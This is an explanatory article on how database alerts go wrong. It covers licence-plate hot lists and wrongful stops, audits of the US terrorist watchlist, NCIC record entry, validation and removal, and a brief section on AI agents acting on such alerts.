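# Acting on database alerts that may be wrong: watchlist errors, confirmation rules and AI agents

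## From a database record to an action

Police forces, border agencies and banks keep records, which are short statements about people and things, such as that a man is wanted for arrest, a car is stolen or an account belongs to someone under sanctions. A watchlist gathers the records that someone wants to be told about when the person or thing turns up. Computers compare passports, licence plates and account names with the list and send an automatic message, called an alert, when something appears to match. Police call this a hit. An alert can mislead because the record was never true, is no longer true or was matched to the wrong person or thing, and the message rarely shows which. The usual safeguard is confirmation, a check made before anyone acts.

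On 25 November 2018 Brian Hofer, chair of the Privacy Advisory Commission of Oakland, California, was driving home from a Thanksgiving visit with his brother Jonathan in a rented Kia. The car had been stolen in San Jose that October and later recovered, but its plate number was still on a hot list, a watchlist of licence plates. According to The New York Times' *When License-Plate Surveillance Goes Horribly Wrong* (2019), a fixed camera near the city of Hercules read the plate, the system matched it to the list, and police had the alert within minutes.

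*Complaint and Jury Demand*, by Hofer's lawyer, Glenn Katon (2018), describes what followed. A Contra Costa County sheriff's deputy tailed the car for a while, then ordered it off the motorway into a shopping-centre car park, where two more patrol cars boxed it in. Hofer, still in his seat, asked the deputy to check the brothers' identification. Instead the deputy had him walk backwards towards a drawn gun and handcuffed him. Another deputy pointed a gun at the back of Jonathan's head and slammed him to the ground. The officers searched the car and the suitcases, and only then asked Hofer who he was. He told them he had rented the car through an app called Getaround, which showed an active rental. The deputy rang the company, which confirmed the rental, and the handcuffs came off after about forty minutes. A sergeant then said to Hofer that he had "told the others the 'hit' made no sense."

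These are one side's allegations. KTVU's *Sheriff pays East Bay privacy advocate nearly $50K in license plate* reported that the sheriff settled for $49,500. The sheriff had earlier said that the deputies "followed procedure and acted appropriately" because someone had reported the car stolen, and an occupied stolen car called for a "high-risk" stop, which means guns drawn. Both accounts can be right, because deputies can follow a procedure exactly and still hold two innocent people at gunpoint if the procedure treats the alert as proof that the car is stolen.

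### The links of the chain

A record owner, the body that can later say whether the record is still valid, first enters the record. In Hofer's case, the owner was presumably a police force acting on the October theft report. The record is then copied to a hot list, because the cameras compare plates with that list and not with the theft file itself. When a camera reads a plate and software matches it to the list, an alert appears on somebody's screen. Someone then may or may not confirm the alert, and may or may not act on it. If the facts change or an error comes to light, somebody has to remove or amend the record in every system that holds a copy.

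In Hofer's case, the failure came in correcting the record. KTVU reported that either the police or the rental company had failed to pass on the news that the car was back, but it remains unclear which. Whether a confirmation call would have caught the error depends on the answer. If the police had closed the theft report and the hot list was merely out of date, a call to the record owner would have exposed the mistake before anyone drew a gun. If the company had never told the police, the record owner would have answered, in good faith, that the car was still stolen. The call that ended the stop went to Getaround, which did not own the record but knew who had its car.

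### Three kinds of false alert

A false alert is one that should not lead to action. There are three ways to get one, and each needs its own check.

| Kind of false alert | What has gone wrong | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | The record was false when someone entered it | Compare it with the document behind it, such as the theft report or warrant |
| Stale record | The record was true once and is no longer true | Ask someone with current knowledge, normally the record owner |
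| Match error | A sound record has become linked to the wrong person or thing | Compare the person or thing encountered with the full record |

For wrong records, Colorado supplies a run of examples. The list of cases in the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) includes three drivers there whom police pulled over again and again because officers had put their plate numbers on a hot list by mistake. Reading the plate by eye could not have helped these drivers, since the number on the car really was the number on the list. Only someone who went back to the case file could have seen that the number did not belong there. (Records of Hofer's own stop have gone wrong in the same way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 248*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates it to 23 November, two days early.)

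The record in Hofer's case was out of date. It would still have passed a document check, because the theft had happened and had been reported. The Institute for Justice lists another stop with the same cause, in Greenville, South Carolina, in 2022. Officers had left a recovered rental car on a hot list and then detained the two women driving it.

Denise Green's case is close to the reverse of Hofer's. On a March night in 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750. Judge William Sessions (2014) recounts the stop in *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco*. The photograph was too blurred to read. The officers in the camera car already had a suspect in custody, so one radioed the number to dispatch to ask whether it was wanted, in case a colleague nearby could act on it. Dispatch replied that it was, and that it belonged to a grey GMC truck. Green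 was driving a burgundy Lexus. A sergeant who had heard the radio traffic followed her and stopped behind her at a red light with her plate in plain view, but never read past the first three characters. At least four officers drew their guns, and the sergeant handcuffed her while she knelt, before he ran the full number and found that her car had never been reported stolen. He later admitted that if he had read the whole plate, he would have had no grounds for the stop.

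In Green's case, an officer confirmed that the record existed, but nobody confirmed that it was about her car. San Francisco trained its officers to read the plate by eye and to check in the system whether the number was wanted, but no policy specified who had to read the plate. The officer in the camera car could not read it, and the sergeant assumed that he had.

Both of San Francisco's steps could have missed the error in Hofer's case. The Kia's plate matched the listed number, and a second query to a database that nobody had updated would return the same outdated answer as the first. In CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*, Hofer said that a manual check of the plate is necessary but still lets through a plate that correctly matches an incorrect entry.

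Even officers who check a match can miss an error if they compare only the characters on the plate. Gowri Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes a 2020 stop in Aurora, Colorado, in which police made Brittney Gilliam and the children with her lie face down on the pavement. Her plate number matched that of a stolen vehicle, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle with Montana plates, and Gilliam was driving an SUV with Colorado plates. Some alerts involve no plate at all. Police in San Diego, looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking, searched by make, model and colour and got a hit on a different red Alfa Romeo, which had been five miles away at the time of the crime. According to the Institute for Justice, one of the car's three occupants spent nearly a month in jail.

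The institute is a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over their plate readers. By July 2026 it had counted 27 wrongful stops and arrests since 2018, and its list has since grown to 37. Its analysis that month attributed about a third of the 27 to machine error and the rest to people who entered wrong information or misread the system's output. The count is a poor guide to how often such stops and arrests happen, because it relies on press reports and court records and excludes cases involving readers mounted on police cars, such as Green's. But the breakdown suggests that better cameras alone would not have prevented most of the 27.

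### Missed alerts

A missed alert is the opposite failure. A wanted person or stolen car goes by and no message comes because nobody entered the record, someone entered it too late, or the matching failed. The National Crime Information Center (NCIC) is the FBI-run index of wanted people, missing people and stolen property. NCIC's *Introduction* (2026), part of its manual, warns that late entry "reduces or eliminates the possibility of apprehending wanted persons".

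Efforts to avoid missed alerts tend to produce false ones. The Institute for Justice found that officers have entered several variants of a single plate number into plate-reader systems, partly to allow for the cameras' misreadings. This makes the system less likely to miss the wanted car, but it also adds numbers to the list that may belong to other drivers.

People who keep watchlists have reason to fear missed alerts more than false ones, probably because the consequences fall on different people. When Pat Yoes, the president of the National Fraternal Order of Police, defended plate readers to CBS News, his examples were an abduction and an armed driver on the way to a target. If a camera fails to flag that driver, people may die, and there will be an inquiry into why the list did not work. A false alert affects a stranger, usually ends at the roadside with an apology or some paperwork,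 and may never be counted. Brooks Jarosz reported in *Oakland privacy advocate sues sheriff after license plate readers target his car* that the police agencies KTVU had asked for records did not audit for mistakes like the one in Hofer's case. An organisation that counts missed alerts but not false ones will gradually come to accept more false ones.

The drift can be avoided. Under the NCIC rules, an agency that asks about a record and gets no proper answer by the deadline sends a second request, with a copy to the official who oversees the entering agency's use of the system. That official's response must include cancelling the record. Cancelling it creates some risk of a missed alert, but removes a record that nobody has confirmed.

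### When an AI agent receives the alert

So far, a person has acted on the alert. Increasingly, an AI agent may do so. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, not only to answer questions. A tool is an operation that the surrounding software lets the system call, such as looking up a record, sending a message or freezing an account. The agent receives the alert as data and selects a tool. The software runs the tool and returns the result, and the agent selects the next step. For example, a bank's agent might receive an alert that a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list. It might have one tool that fetches the customer's date of birth and another that blocks the payment.

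Automation shortens the time between an alert and the action taken on it. Minutes passed between the camera's reading of Hofer's plate and the stop, and a deputy spent some of them driving behind him. There was time to make a call, but nobody did. Flock Safety, a large plate-reader company, advertises a drone system in which a hot-list hit can prepare a drone for launch with the car's location already loaded, so that a pilot can launch it with one click. US aviation rules require some human oversight of such flights. Where no such rule applies, an AI agent could also give the final go-ahead, and there would be no pause before the action unless somebody had deliberately built one in.

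Using an agent also changes the scale of errors. A careless officer affects the people that officer meets, but a single agent design can handle every alert an organisation receives. If it has a flaw, such as treating the word "stolen" as current whatever the date on the record, that flaw is repeated wherever the agent is in use. The Institute for Justice cites Flock marketing that claims more than 20 billion plate readings a month. Even the small share of those that can match a hot list would be a large number of alerts.

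NCIC instructs officials to evaluate its information along with the other facts they know. An officer at the roadside can see the make and colour of the car, who is in it, and whether the driver seems baffled, but an agent has only what its tools return. If a lookup returns a plate number and a status but not a description of the vehicle, the agent cannot tell that the record is for a grey truck and the car is a burgundy Lexus.

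This disadvantage is easy to overstate. The sergeant who stopped Green knew about the truck and the Lexus but went ahead with the stop. By Hofer's account, a sergeant at his stop thought the hit made no sense, yet officers kept their guns drawn. What the officers knew did little to help either driver, because nothing required the officers to act on it. Software can compare make, model and colour on every alert without getting tired or excited, and can ask the record owner a question before anything irreversible happens. It will do so only if its designers give it the right tools and require these checks before it acts.

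### What must be known before acting

What must be known before acting on an alert depends partly on the three ways an alert can be false: the record may have been wrong when it was entered, it may have become out of date, or it may concern a different person or thing. It also depends on the action. In *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that officers can be liable for a high-risk stop when all they have is a reasonable suspicion that the vehicle is stolen. The same suspicion may well be enough for an ordinary stop, in which a deputy walks up to the window and asks for the rental agreement.

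Even a fully accurate alert does not justify every action. The NCIC manual gives the example of a stolen car found two years after the theft. The record may be correct, the plate may match, and the owner may still want the car back. But the manual warns that the hit alone would not justify an arrest, because by then the driver may well be someone who bought the car without knowing it was stolen.

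## How often watchlist records are wrong at the source

Some of the best public evidence on how often records are wrong before anyone matches them to a person comes from the US terrorist watchlist. Auditors for the Justice Department's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, compared entries on the list with the files behind them and published results in 2005, 2007 and 2009. Their best-known figures are 38, 45 and 35 percent. None of these is the share of people on the list who do not belong there, though people often quote them that way.

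### How a name gets onto the list

Before 2003 the US government used at least a dozen separate terrorist watchlists. The FBI-run Threat Screening Center, called the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025, merged them and still keeps the combined list. The centre relies on intelligence and law-enforcement agencies to nominate people, and it accepts or rejects each nomination.

*Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the standards for inclusion. The usual standard is reasonable suspicion that a person is engaged in terrorism, has been, or intends to be, which includes preparing or aiding it. The record must also contain enough identifying detail for a screener to tell whether a traveller is the person listed. People on the No Fly List, a subset of the watchlist, may not board flights to,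 from or over the United States. To be put on it, a person must also pose a threat of attacking an aircraft, the US homeland or an American government facility abroad, or of committing some other violent act of terrorism that he or she is capable of. People on the Selectee List can fly but get extra screening, and the government keeps the additional criteria for that list secret. Agencies use another subset mainly for immigration and visa checks. It contains people who do not meet the reasonable suspicion standard but have some connection with people who do.

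The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009) describes how the FBI added people from its own cases to the watchlist at the time. A field office that opened a terrorism investigation had ten working days to send a nomination form to a headquarters unit, which checked it for completeness and accuracy. Forms from international cases then went to the National Counterterrorism Center, which entered the person in a classified database and passed the details to the screening centre. Forms from domestic cases went directly to the screening centre. Staff there made a final check, and every night the system copied the list to the databases used by border officers, consulates, airport screeners and police. Closing an investigation did not by itself take anyone off the list; the agent on the case had to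 request the removal, using the same form and route.

The FBI also nominates people during preliminary investigations, while it is still trying to find out whether they have any link to terrorism. A record can therefore be correct, in that the FBI had a qualifying case, and still name someone innocent. The auditors checked whether records matched their files, their copies in other systems and the rules on who belonged on the list, not whether the people named were terrorists.

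### The first audits

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2005) describes a combined watchlist database put together in a hurry. The centre kept two versions that should have matched, but in January 2005 they differed by 217,387 records. The auditors picked 59 records from an FBI file and traced them into the database. Eight were missing from one of the two versions, and five contained inaccuracies.

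The auditors also looked at handling codes, which tell an officer what to do on meeting the person. At least 31,954 records put the person in an "armed and dangerous" category but carried a code for the lowest level of response, under which the officer did not have to contact the centre. Staff could not explain the mismatch across the whole database, but in a smaller set of FBI records the auditors traced it to a program that converted one set of codes into another. FBI officials said their instructions had been to mark the lowest-level records as armed and dangerous. The handling codes in those records were right but the category was wrong, so an officer could have read that a low-priority subject was likely to be armed, which could lead to harm at a roadside stop even if the person belonged on the list.

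By April 2007 the list had grown to 724,442 records. The inspector general, Glenn Fine, explained in his Senate testimony that year, *Watching the Watchlist*, that these covered only about 300,000 people, because each alias or variant set of details gets its own record. The centre had meanwhile increased the staff working on nominations and data quality from 12 to 34, and the auditors returned to check whether the records had improved.

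For that 2007 audit, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General tested 105 records that had already passed the centre's routine quality review, either on arrival or after an encounter had brought a problem to light. In 38 percent of them the auditors still found errors or inconsistencies:

- 35 records had identifying details that differed between the combined list and the databases of the agencies that had supplied or were using the information.
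- 7 had not reached all the screening systems they should have reached.
- 5 carried the wrong handling instructions.

These add up to 47 faults, but 38 percent of 105 is 40 records, so some records must have had more than one fault. By far the most common fault was a disagreement between copies. This means at least one copy may be wrong, but it doesn't show which one, or that the person should be off the list. The seven missing copies would have caused missed alerts, not false ones.

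The auditors traced some such disagreements to how the FBI entered records of its own international suspects. Its analysts typed them directly into the system that police query and sent a separate form to the National Counterterrorism Center. They often entered details from the case file in the police system but left them off the form. Information that the counterterrorism centre added later was often not passed back. Among 50 FBI additions and changes that the auditors selected, 16 records contained 28 inconsistencies between systems. Domestic records, which went through the screening centre as normal, were generally accurate.

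The auditors also found 6,262 duplicates, records that matched at least one other record in all five main identifying fields. At least a fifth of these had discrepancies in their handling instructions, identifying details or the systems they were supposed to be sent to. In one pair for the same person, one record warned of violent tendencies and an arrest warrant and the other mentioned neither, so an officer who saw only the second would have missed both warnings.

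### Why the intensive review worked

The same audit, however, found no inaccuracies or inconsistencies in 15 No Fly List records that the centre had reviewed. The centre went through every record on the list after a White House-level committee issued guidance in July 2006 on how to apply the list's criteria. When it finished at the end of January 2007, it had concluded that the list should shrink from 71,872 records to 34,230.

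Fifteen is a small sample. If the auditors had drawn the records at random, a clean result would still be compatible with a true error rate as high as about 18 percent. With an error rate of 38 percent, however, the chance of drawing 15 clean records would be 0.62^15, or less than one in a thousand. So the special review probably did improve the records. The auditors checked that the details agreed across databases and that the centre's final decision on each record had taken effect, but they did not reassess whether the person was dangerous.

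The centre recommended moving 22,412 No Fly List records to the Selectee List, where the people concerned would still face extra screening, and decided that another 5,086 needed neither list. Many of these reductions came from applying clearer criteria to people whose names and birth dates may have been accurate, so the halving of the No Fly List does not mean that half of its records were false. Moving to the Selectee List still makes a large difference to a traveller, who can then fly after being searched.

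The routine review was less clearly defined. The centre's written procedures, last revised in August 2005, did not specify which fields and supporting documents an analyst should compare, or what to do about errors. The auditors saw some analysts read all the documents behind a record while others relied on a summary, so a record could pass this review without anyone having looked at the evidence for it. New analysts worked alone after a few days of training, and nobody regularly checked their work.

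Many of the mistakes had also arrived with the nominations, and the centre needed the nominating agencies to resolve them. It found problems faster than the agencies fixed them, and the gap between problems identified and problems dealt with grew from 177 to 2,514 between November 2006 and March 2007. A sample of 51 problems had stayed open for an average of 80 days, during which the faulty records could remain in use.

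The intensive method was hard to extend to the full database. Reviewing the No Fly List took between six and seven months, at roughly 11,000 records a month, while the full database was growing by more than 20,000 a month. The centre said it would finish a record-by-record review of the full database by the end of 2007. The auditors doubted this, partly because the centre was counting records that had only been through the routine review, some of them more than once.

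By 2007, the centre's redress office, which handles travellers' complaints about the watchlist, had closed 388 cases since January 2005. It found that 45 percent of the watchlist records involved needed changing or deleting. Its reviewers consult the nominating agency and check the underlying intelligence, so they find problems that a comparison of fields would miss. The 45 percent is not an error rate for the whole list, because these records had already caused someone enough trouble to complain, and "changing" includes adding new information to a record that rightly stays. But it is good evidence that a complaint should be treated as a sign that the record may be wrong. The auditors also recommended that the centre review records that repeatedly produced encounters, without waiting for a complaint.

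### The 35 percent figure

The 2009 audit is the most often cited, and its most cited figure is 35 percent. Courthouse News (2009) reported that 35 percent of 68,669 suspected terrorists on the list "were based on outdated information". The ACLU called the same figure an error rate in the headline of *FBI Inspector General Reports 35 Percent Error Rate On Terror Watchlist*, and Caroline Fredrickson, who ran the group's Washington office, said the audit strongly suggested that the government was wrongly identifying hundreds of thousands of people as terrorists.

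The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General had counted something narrower. The 68,669 were identities that the list attributed to the FBI, and one person can have several. Nearly 24,000 of them had a case label that was out of date or unrelated to terrorism. An out-of-date label is a reason to review the case, because the investigation may have closed years ago, or it may still be open and the label needs correcting.

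At three field offices, in Los Angeles, Miami and Minneapolis, the auditors found 261 such identities, which belonged to 101 people. The FBI was still investigating 39 of these people or could otherwise justify keeping them on the list. Three more were special cases, including one record that came from a faulty data import. The FBI removed the remaining 59 because it had closed the investigation or could give no justification for listing them. On average they had stayed on the list for 1,112 days after their cases closed, and two of them were dead. Screening staff had encountered ten of the 59 a total of 49 times while they should not have been on the list. The auditors also checked 39 records with similar labels from FBI headquarters, and in 31 of those the case was closed or the FBI could not determine why the person was listed.

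This is alarming, and it is much stronger evidence of wrongful listing than the 35 percent itself. Multiplying the two figures gives about a fifth, but not a reliable estimate of the share of the FBI's identities that should have been removed. The 101 people came from only 29 investigations at three offices, so a few large closed cases could have pushed the share up or down, and one figure counts people while the other counts identities. Applying the 35 percent to the whole watchlist is even less reliable, because the auditors had examined only about 6 percent of the 1.1 million identities then on it. The result, about 385,000, would also be a count of identities rather than people, since the list held only some 400,000 people, with more than two identities each on average.

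The auditors separately started from the investigations and checked whether the FBI had followed its policy. These cases came from the same three offices and dated from October 2005 to March 2008.

| What the auditors asked | Cases checked | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Did the FBI nominate the subject? | 216 opened or closed investigations | 32 (15 percent) |
| Did it complete the nomination on time? | 95 opened investigations with a nomination | 74 (78 percent) |
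| Did the agent add a newly found identifier, such as a passport number? | 12 open cases with a new identifier | 8 (67 percent) |
| Did the subject come off when the case closed? | 85 closed investigations | 7 (8 percent) |
| Did the subject come off on time? | The same 85 | 61 (72 percent) |

The highest figure in the table, 78 percent, is about people who should have been on the list sooner. The 67 percent figure is based on only twelve cases, so it is weak evidence about the list as a whole. Missing identifiers, such as passport numbers, make it harder for an officer to recognise the right person and to clear somebody with a similar name.

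The closed cases bear most directly on wrongful listing. The FBI had properly removed the subject, or had good reason to keep the name, in only 17 of the 85. Most of the failures were delays rather than permanent omissions, and removal took an average of 60 days. During those delays, officials had 13 encounters with nine of the people. At least once, they mistook somebody else for a person who should already have been off the list, so the false alert resulted from both an outdated record and a matching error.

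The auditors were harshest about records that did not come from FBI investigations. An official in the FBI's fingerprint division estimated that the division had nominated about 50,000 people detained by the US military since 2002, mostly in Afghanistan and Iraq. Many nominations arrived with little or no explanation of why the person was suspected, and the division had no formal process for updating or removing them. It saw itself as passing on the military's nominations and did not review each one, but the list showed the FBI as the source. The FBI and the Defense Department could therefore each assume that the other owned the records. After the auditors asked about this, the two agencies agreed in October 2008 that the Defense Department would handle its own nominations and the FBI would review the old ones.

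### Wrong records and wrongly listed people

If a suspect has three records, one for each alias, and one record has the wrong passport number, a test of the records gives an error rate of 33 percent even though the person belongs on the list. If the FBI then clears the suspect and someone corrects the passport number, but nobody asks for the records to be removed, all three would pass a test that compares details across databases even though the person no longer belongs on the list. The share of faulty records can therefore overstate or understate the share of people wrongly listed, and there is no fixed ratio between the two.

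Besides wrong and stale records, GAO describes cases in which somebody mistakenly adds an innocent traveller's details to a genuine suspect's record. The record is justified but partly wrong. The traveller will match it perfectly, so comparing more fields at the airport would only make the match look better.

Someone deciding how to act on an alert needs yet another figure: the share of alerts that point to a person who should not face that action. None of the audits measured this share, which depends partly on how often each record produces an alert. A dormant record with a false birth date may never affect anyone, while the ten people in the 2009 sample averaged almost five encounters each.

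### The list since 2009

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reviewed the FBI's nominations again in *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's management of terrorist watchlist nominations* (2014), which assessed changes the FBI had made between 2009 and 2012 and the effect of the failed attack of 25 December 2009. According to Government Executive's *The FBI Has Built a Better Terrorist Watchlist* (2014), the inspector general found considerable progress in the list's accuracy and timeliness.

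Removal was still slow for some people. Courthouse News reported that, for people not under investigation, the FBI typically took 44 business days to add a name to the No Fly List and about 78 days to take someone off the watchlist after deciding that the person no longer posed a threat. The Washington Examiner's *FBI needs two weeks to add person to terrorist watch list* reported that the FBI's case system also did not track whether an agent had submitted a subject to the watchlist, so the bureau needed other agencies' help to list the people it had nominated. Without that record, the FBI would find it hard to notice which names it had forgotten to withdraw.

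No error rate for individual records appears to have been published since 2009, so the old percentages are poor estimates of the list's current accuracy. They may well be too high, given the improvement in 2014, but nobody outside the government can say by how much.

Even the size of the list is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* notes that the centre does not publish a count. It cites media reports that about 2 million known or suspected terrorists were on the list at the end of 2023. In January 2025, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, gave a figure of about 1.1 million.

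The most recent public numbers on mistakes come from complaints by US persons (citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents). They sent the Department of Homeland Security roughly 20,000 inquiries about travel problems between December 2021 and September 2023. GAO found that only 289 of these concerned the watchlist. Most of the others had causes such as random selection for screening. Of the 289 people, 171 kept their status, 88 were removed from the list, nine were moved to a less restrictive part of it, and 21 had never been on it but had been mistaken for someone who was.

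Excluding the 21, about a third of the people who complained and were actually on the list came off it. That is a high proportion, but it does not mean that a third of all Americans on the list are there by mistake. The government generally refuses to confirm or deny that a person is on the list, so those who complain are mostly people who have had trouble while travelling and suspect the reason. Some of the 88 may also have met the standard when an agency nominated them and stopped meeting it later. The figures also omit people who are wrongly on the list but never fly, or who attribute a delay to bad luck.

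Complaints are a haphazard way to find errors. Agencies can instead review records on a schedule, and the centre is supposed to review those of US persons twice a year. In March 2025 GAO recommended that the centre start monitoring whether it keeps to that timetable. It also recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center set up an annual review of its own nominations of US persons and set deadlines for removing and amending such records. The counterterrorism centre replied that it already gives priority to reviewing the records of US persons. GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies, and every agency that commented agreed with those addressed to it. By August 2025 the agencies had carried out one.

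## How records that were once right go out of date

A stolen-car record is correct only until somebody finds the car. The owner may then be driving a car that police databases still list as stolen, until the force that entered the record removes it and every system with a copy is updated. Outdated records stayed on the terrorist watchlist for weeks or years, but with a stolen car a delay of a few hours can cause a false alert, because the owner may drive it home on the day the police recover it.

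### From the theft report to the patrol car

A stolen-vehicle record begins with a theft report. The force that holds the report should make the entry, according to *Vehicle File* (2026), the vehicle chapter of the NCIC manual, which UCJIS, Utah's criminal-justice information system, posts online. The force must have the paperwork on file and keep the entry up to date. It cannot enter a rental car just because a customer has failed to return it. The police need an official theft report, or a complaint that has led to a warrant for an offence such as embezzlement.

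Stolen licence plates have their own file and a similar rule. In states where cars carry two plates, a thief might take only one. According to UCJIS's *License Plate File* (2026), the police may enter the stolen plate's number only after the person reporting the theft assures them that nobody will use the remaining plate on a vehicle. Otherwise, the victim could set off the alert by driving with that plate.

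NCIC sets no deadline in hours for entering a car. Police must enter the record "as soon as possible" once they have the required details and documents, whereas they have two hours to enter a missing person under 21. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Validation Officer Training Handout* (2026), which is a few months older than the current NCIC manual, gives a limit of three days for most records. Police should check the plate and the car against registration files before entering the record, but they may enter it first and check afterwards if they cannot access those files. The rules therefore favour speed over accuracy when the two conflict. Wisconsin partly makes up for this by having a second person check each entry, preferably on the same shift.

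The record then spreads to other systems. States keep their own databases of stolen cars alongside NCIC, and the two may not match. For example, a sample error report in the Wisconsin handout includes a car that is in NCIC but missing from the state's database. In California, the motor vehicle department also puts a notice on the car's registration file. Under *Cal. Veh. Code § 10504*, the notice stays until the state's Department of Justice sends a deletion.

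Plate readers, or ALPRs, work from yet another copy. Flock Safety told the Electronic Frontier Foundation that local agencies add plates to the NCIC list and remove them, and that the FBI sends the list to local agencies (*Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*). By then, five or more systems may list a car stolen in California: the police force's own files, the state database, NCIC, the registration file and one or more hot lists.

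### Taking the record out again

If another force finds the car, it confirms the record with the force that entered it, then attaches a message called a locate to the NCIC record. NCIC notifies the entering force, which should clear the record. If it doesn't, NCIC retires the record ten days after the recovery date.

In *NCIC Clearance*, a Utah dispatch centre's instructions for its staff, the last step after clearing a record is to run the car through NCIC again to make sure the record has gone. That search can show that the central record is gone, but a hot list copied from NCIC that morning may still contain the plate.

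The entering force must remove a record immediately once it has documentation that the record is no longer valid, so removal depends on the news reaching the force. If an owner finds the car two streets away and tells nobody, the record stays in place. The ten-day rule does not help, because the ten days begin only when there is a locate. This may be what happened with Brian Hofer's rental car.

### Validation and retention

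To catch outdated records that nobody has cleared, NCIC sends each record back to the force that entered it for validation, first when the record is 60 to 90 days old and then once a year. The force has to compare the entry with its supporting documents and consult someone who would know, such as the victim. For a stolen-car record in Wisconsin, the validation officer asks the owner, or the insurer if it has paid out, whether the car is still missing. If neither is available, the force may decide for itself whether to keep the record.

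The record of a car entered in October comes up for validation in January. If the same timetable applied in 2018, the record of the car Hofer rented, which was stolen that October, would have had its first check about six weeks after deputies stopped him. Validation limits how long a forgotten record can stay in the database, but it comes too late to help an owner who gets the car back within days.

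A state can choose to validate its car records only once, 60 to 90 days after entry. A record for a car entered in January 2026 with its vehicle identification number (VIN), the serial number that identifies the car itself, could then stay in NCIC until the end of 2030 with no scheduled check after the spring of 2026.

If a police force doesn't validate a record, NCIC sends a warning after about a month and retires the record about a month later. But a force can validate records without checking them. Wisconsin's validation website lets an officer certify a whole month's records at once, and those records then look the same as ones the officer checked by telephoning the owner.

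Records also have a maximum life, whether or not anyone has validated them.

| Record in NCIC | When NCIC retires it if nobody removes it |
|---|---|
| Stolen car with a VIN or a number the owner has marked on it | 31 December of the fourth year after the year of entry |
| Stolen car without either number | After 90 days |
| Car connected with a felony | After 90 days |
| Car with a locate on its record | Ten days after recovery |
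| Record that nobody has validated | About two months after the validation request |

Records for cars without a VIN probably have the shorter limit because they rely heavily on the plate, which a thief can swap and the state can replace.

### The age of the copy

Even if a force clears an NCIC record within minutes, a plate reader keeps using its old copy of the data until the next refresh. *Flock Safety* (2024), a chapter of a police dispatch manual, warns dispatchers that Flock updates more slowly than NCIC and that a recovered car can still show as stolen for up to 24 hours. Flock Safety's *The Hotlist* (2023) describes a connection to NCIC, "which is updated daily". That phrase could refer to the FBI's database or to Flock's copy, but the second reading fits the dispatch manual. Neither Axon nor Motorola, two other large suppliers of plate readers, appears to publish how often its copy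 is refreshed.

Some states compile their own list for plate readers to download. The Harford County Sheriff's Office's *License Plate Reader* (2023) says that Maryland's central hot list is refreshed at least twice a day. According to the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension's *License Plate Recognition (LPR) User Guide* (2009), Minnesota issued a new file of about 400,000 records at 4 a.m. and 4 p.m., and each police agency was responsible for downloading it without delay. If an agency missed a download, its list would be another twelve hours out of date. The guide told officers that some of the cars would probably no longer be wanted later the same day.

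The longer the interval between refreshes, the more recovered cars remain on a hot list. Suppose police in a region recover 100 cars a day, evenly spread over the 24 hours, and clear each car's NCIC record immediately. If the hot list refreshes once a day, a recovered car stays on it for 12 hours on average, so the list contains an average of 50 recovered cars. Refreshing twice a day reduces this to 25, and refreshing every hour reduces it to about two. Recovered cars are also more likely to pass a camera than other cars on the list, because their owners are driving them again, while the other cars may be in a garage or have left the region.

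Refreshing the data more often also reduces missed alerts, because records of newly stolen cars reach the cameras sooner. It therefore avoids the usual trade-off between false and missed alerts, and its main drawback is technical.

If the agency that entered a record fails to clear it, however, refreshing the copy does not help, because each new copy repeats the mistake. The Minnesota guide therefore told officers to query the original database and, if the record was still active, to contact the agency that had entered it.

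A copy can also omit information in the original. When an officer queries NCIC about a car with a locate on its record, the reply labels it as a located stolen vehicle. The Minnesota file had no field for that status. Unless the state filtered out located cars, patrol officers using the file could not have distinguished them from cars that were still missing. This could have lasted for up to ten days after a car's recovery.

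### The Los Angeles review

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) has some of the best figures on how often a correctly read plate leads to a car that is not stolen. The review covers August and September 2025, when the department's cameras read 210,568,103 plates.

The alert data are narrower because they come only from the Axon cameras inside about 1,500 patrol cars and leave out the results of alerts from the 140 cameras on patrol-car roofs. The Axon cameras produced about 50,180 alerts for only 5,911 different plates. Many alerts were duplicates because several patrol cars went to the same scene and each car's camera read the same plate. After an alert, the officer could pick one outcome from a menu.

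| What the inspector general found | Number |
|---|---|
| Plate correct; officer chose "no action taken" or chose nothing | 4,575 alerts |
| Plate correct; outcome entered did not match what had happened | 1,182 alerts |
| Plate correct; car turned out not to be stolen | 161 alerts |
| Stolen cars recovered "without incident" | 337 |
| Stolen plates found on cars that nobody had reported stolen | 24 |
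| Stops that led to arrests | 68 stops, 74 arrests |
| Pursuits | 9 |

These categories overlap. The first three rows alone add up to 5,918, which is seven more than the number of plates.

In the 161 alerts, the cameras had read the plates correctly, unlike Denise Green's. The inspector general explained that delays in updating records can leave a plate on a hot list after the car is recovered, but the review does not show how many of the 161 alerts had that cause. Some of the records may have been wrong from the start.

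404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* quotes the department as generally blaming such cases on "the timing of record updates outside of the Department's control", for example when another force or a car's owner is slow to clear a plate. This is plausible. LAPD has a unit that works round the clock to enter and remove stolen cars in the state database, but only for LAPD's own records. If a car stolen in another city turns up in Los Angeles, the other city's police have to take it off the list. But without a count of how many of the 161 plates each force had entered, nobody can tell how many of the mistakes were LAPD's own.

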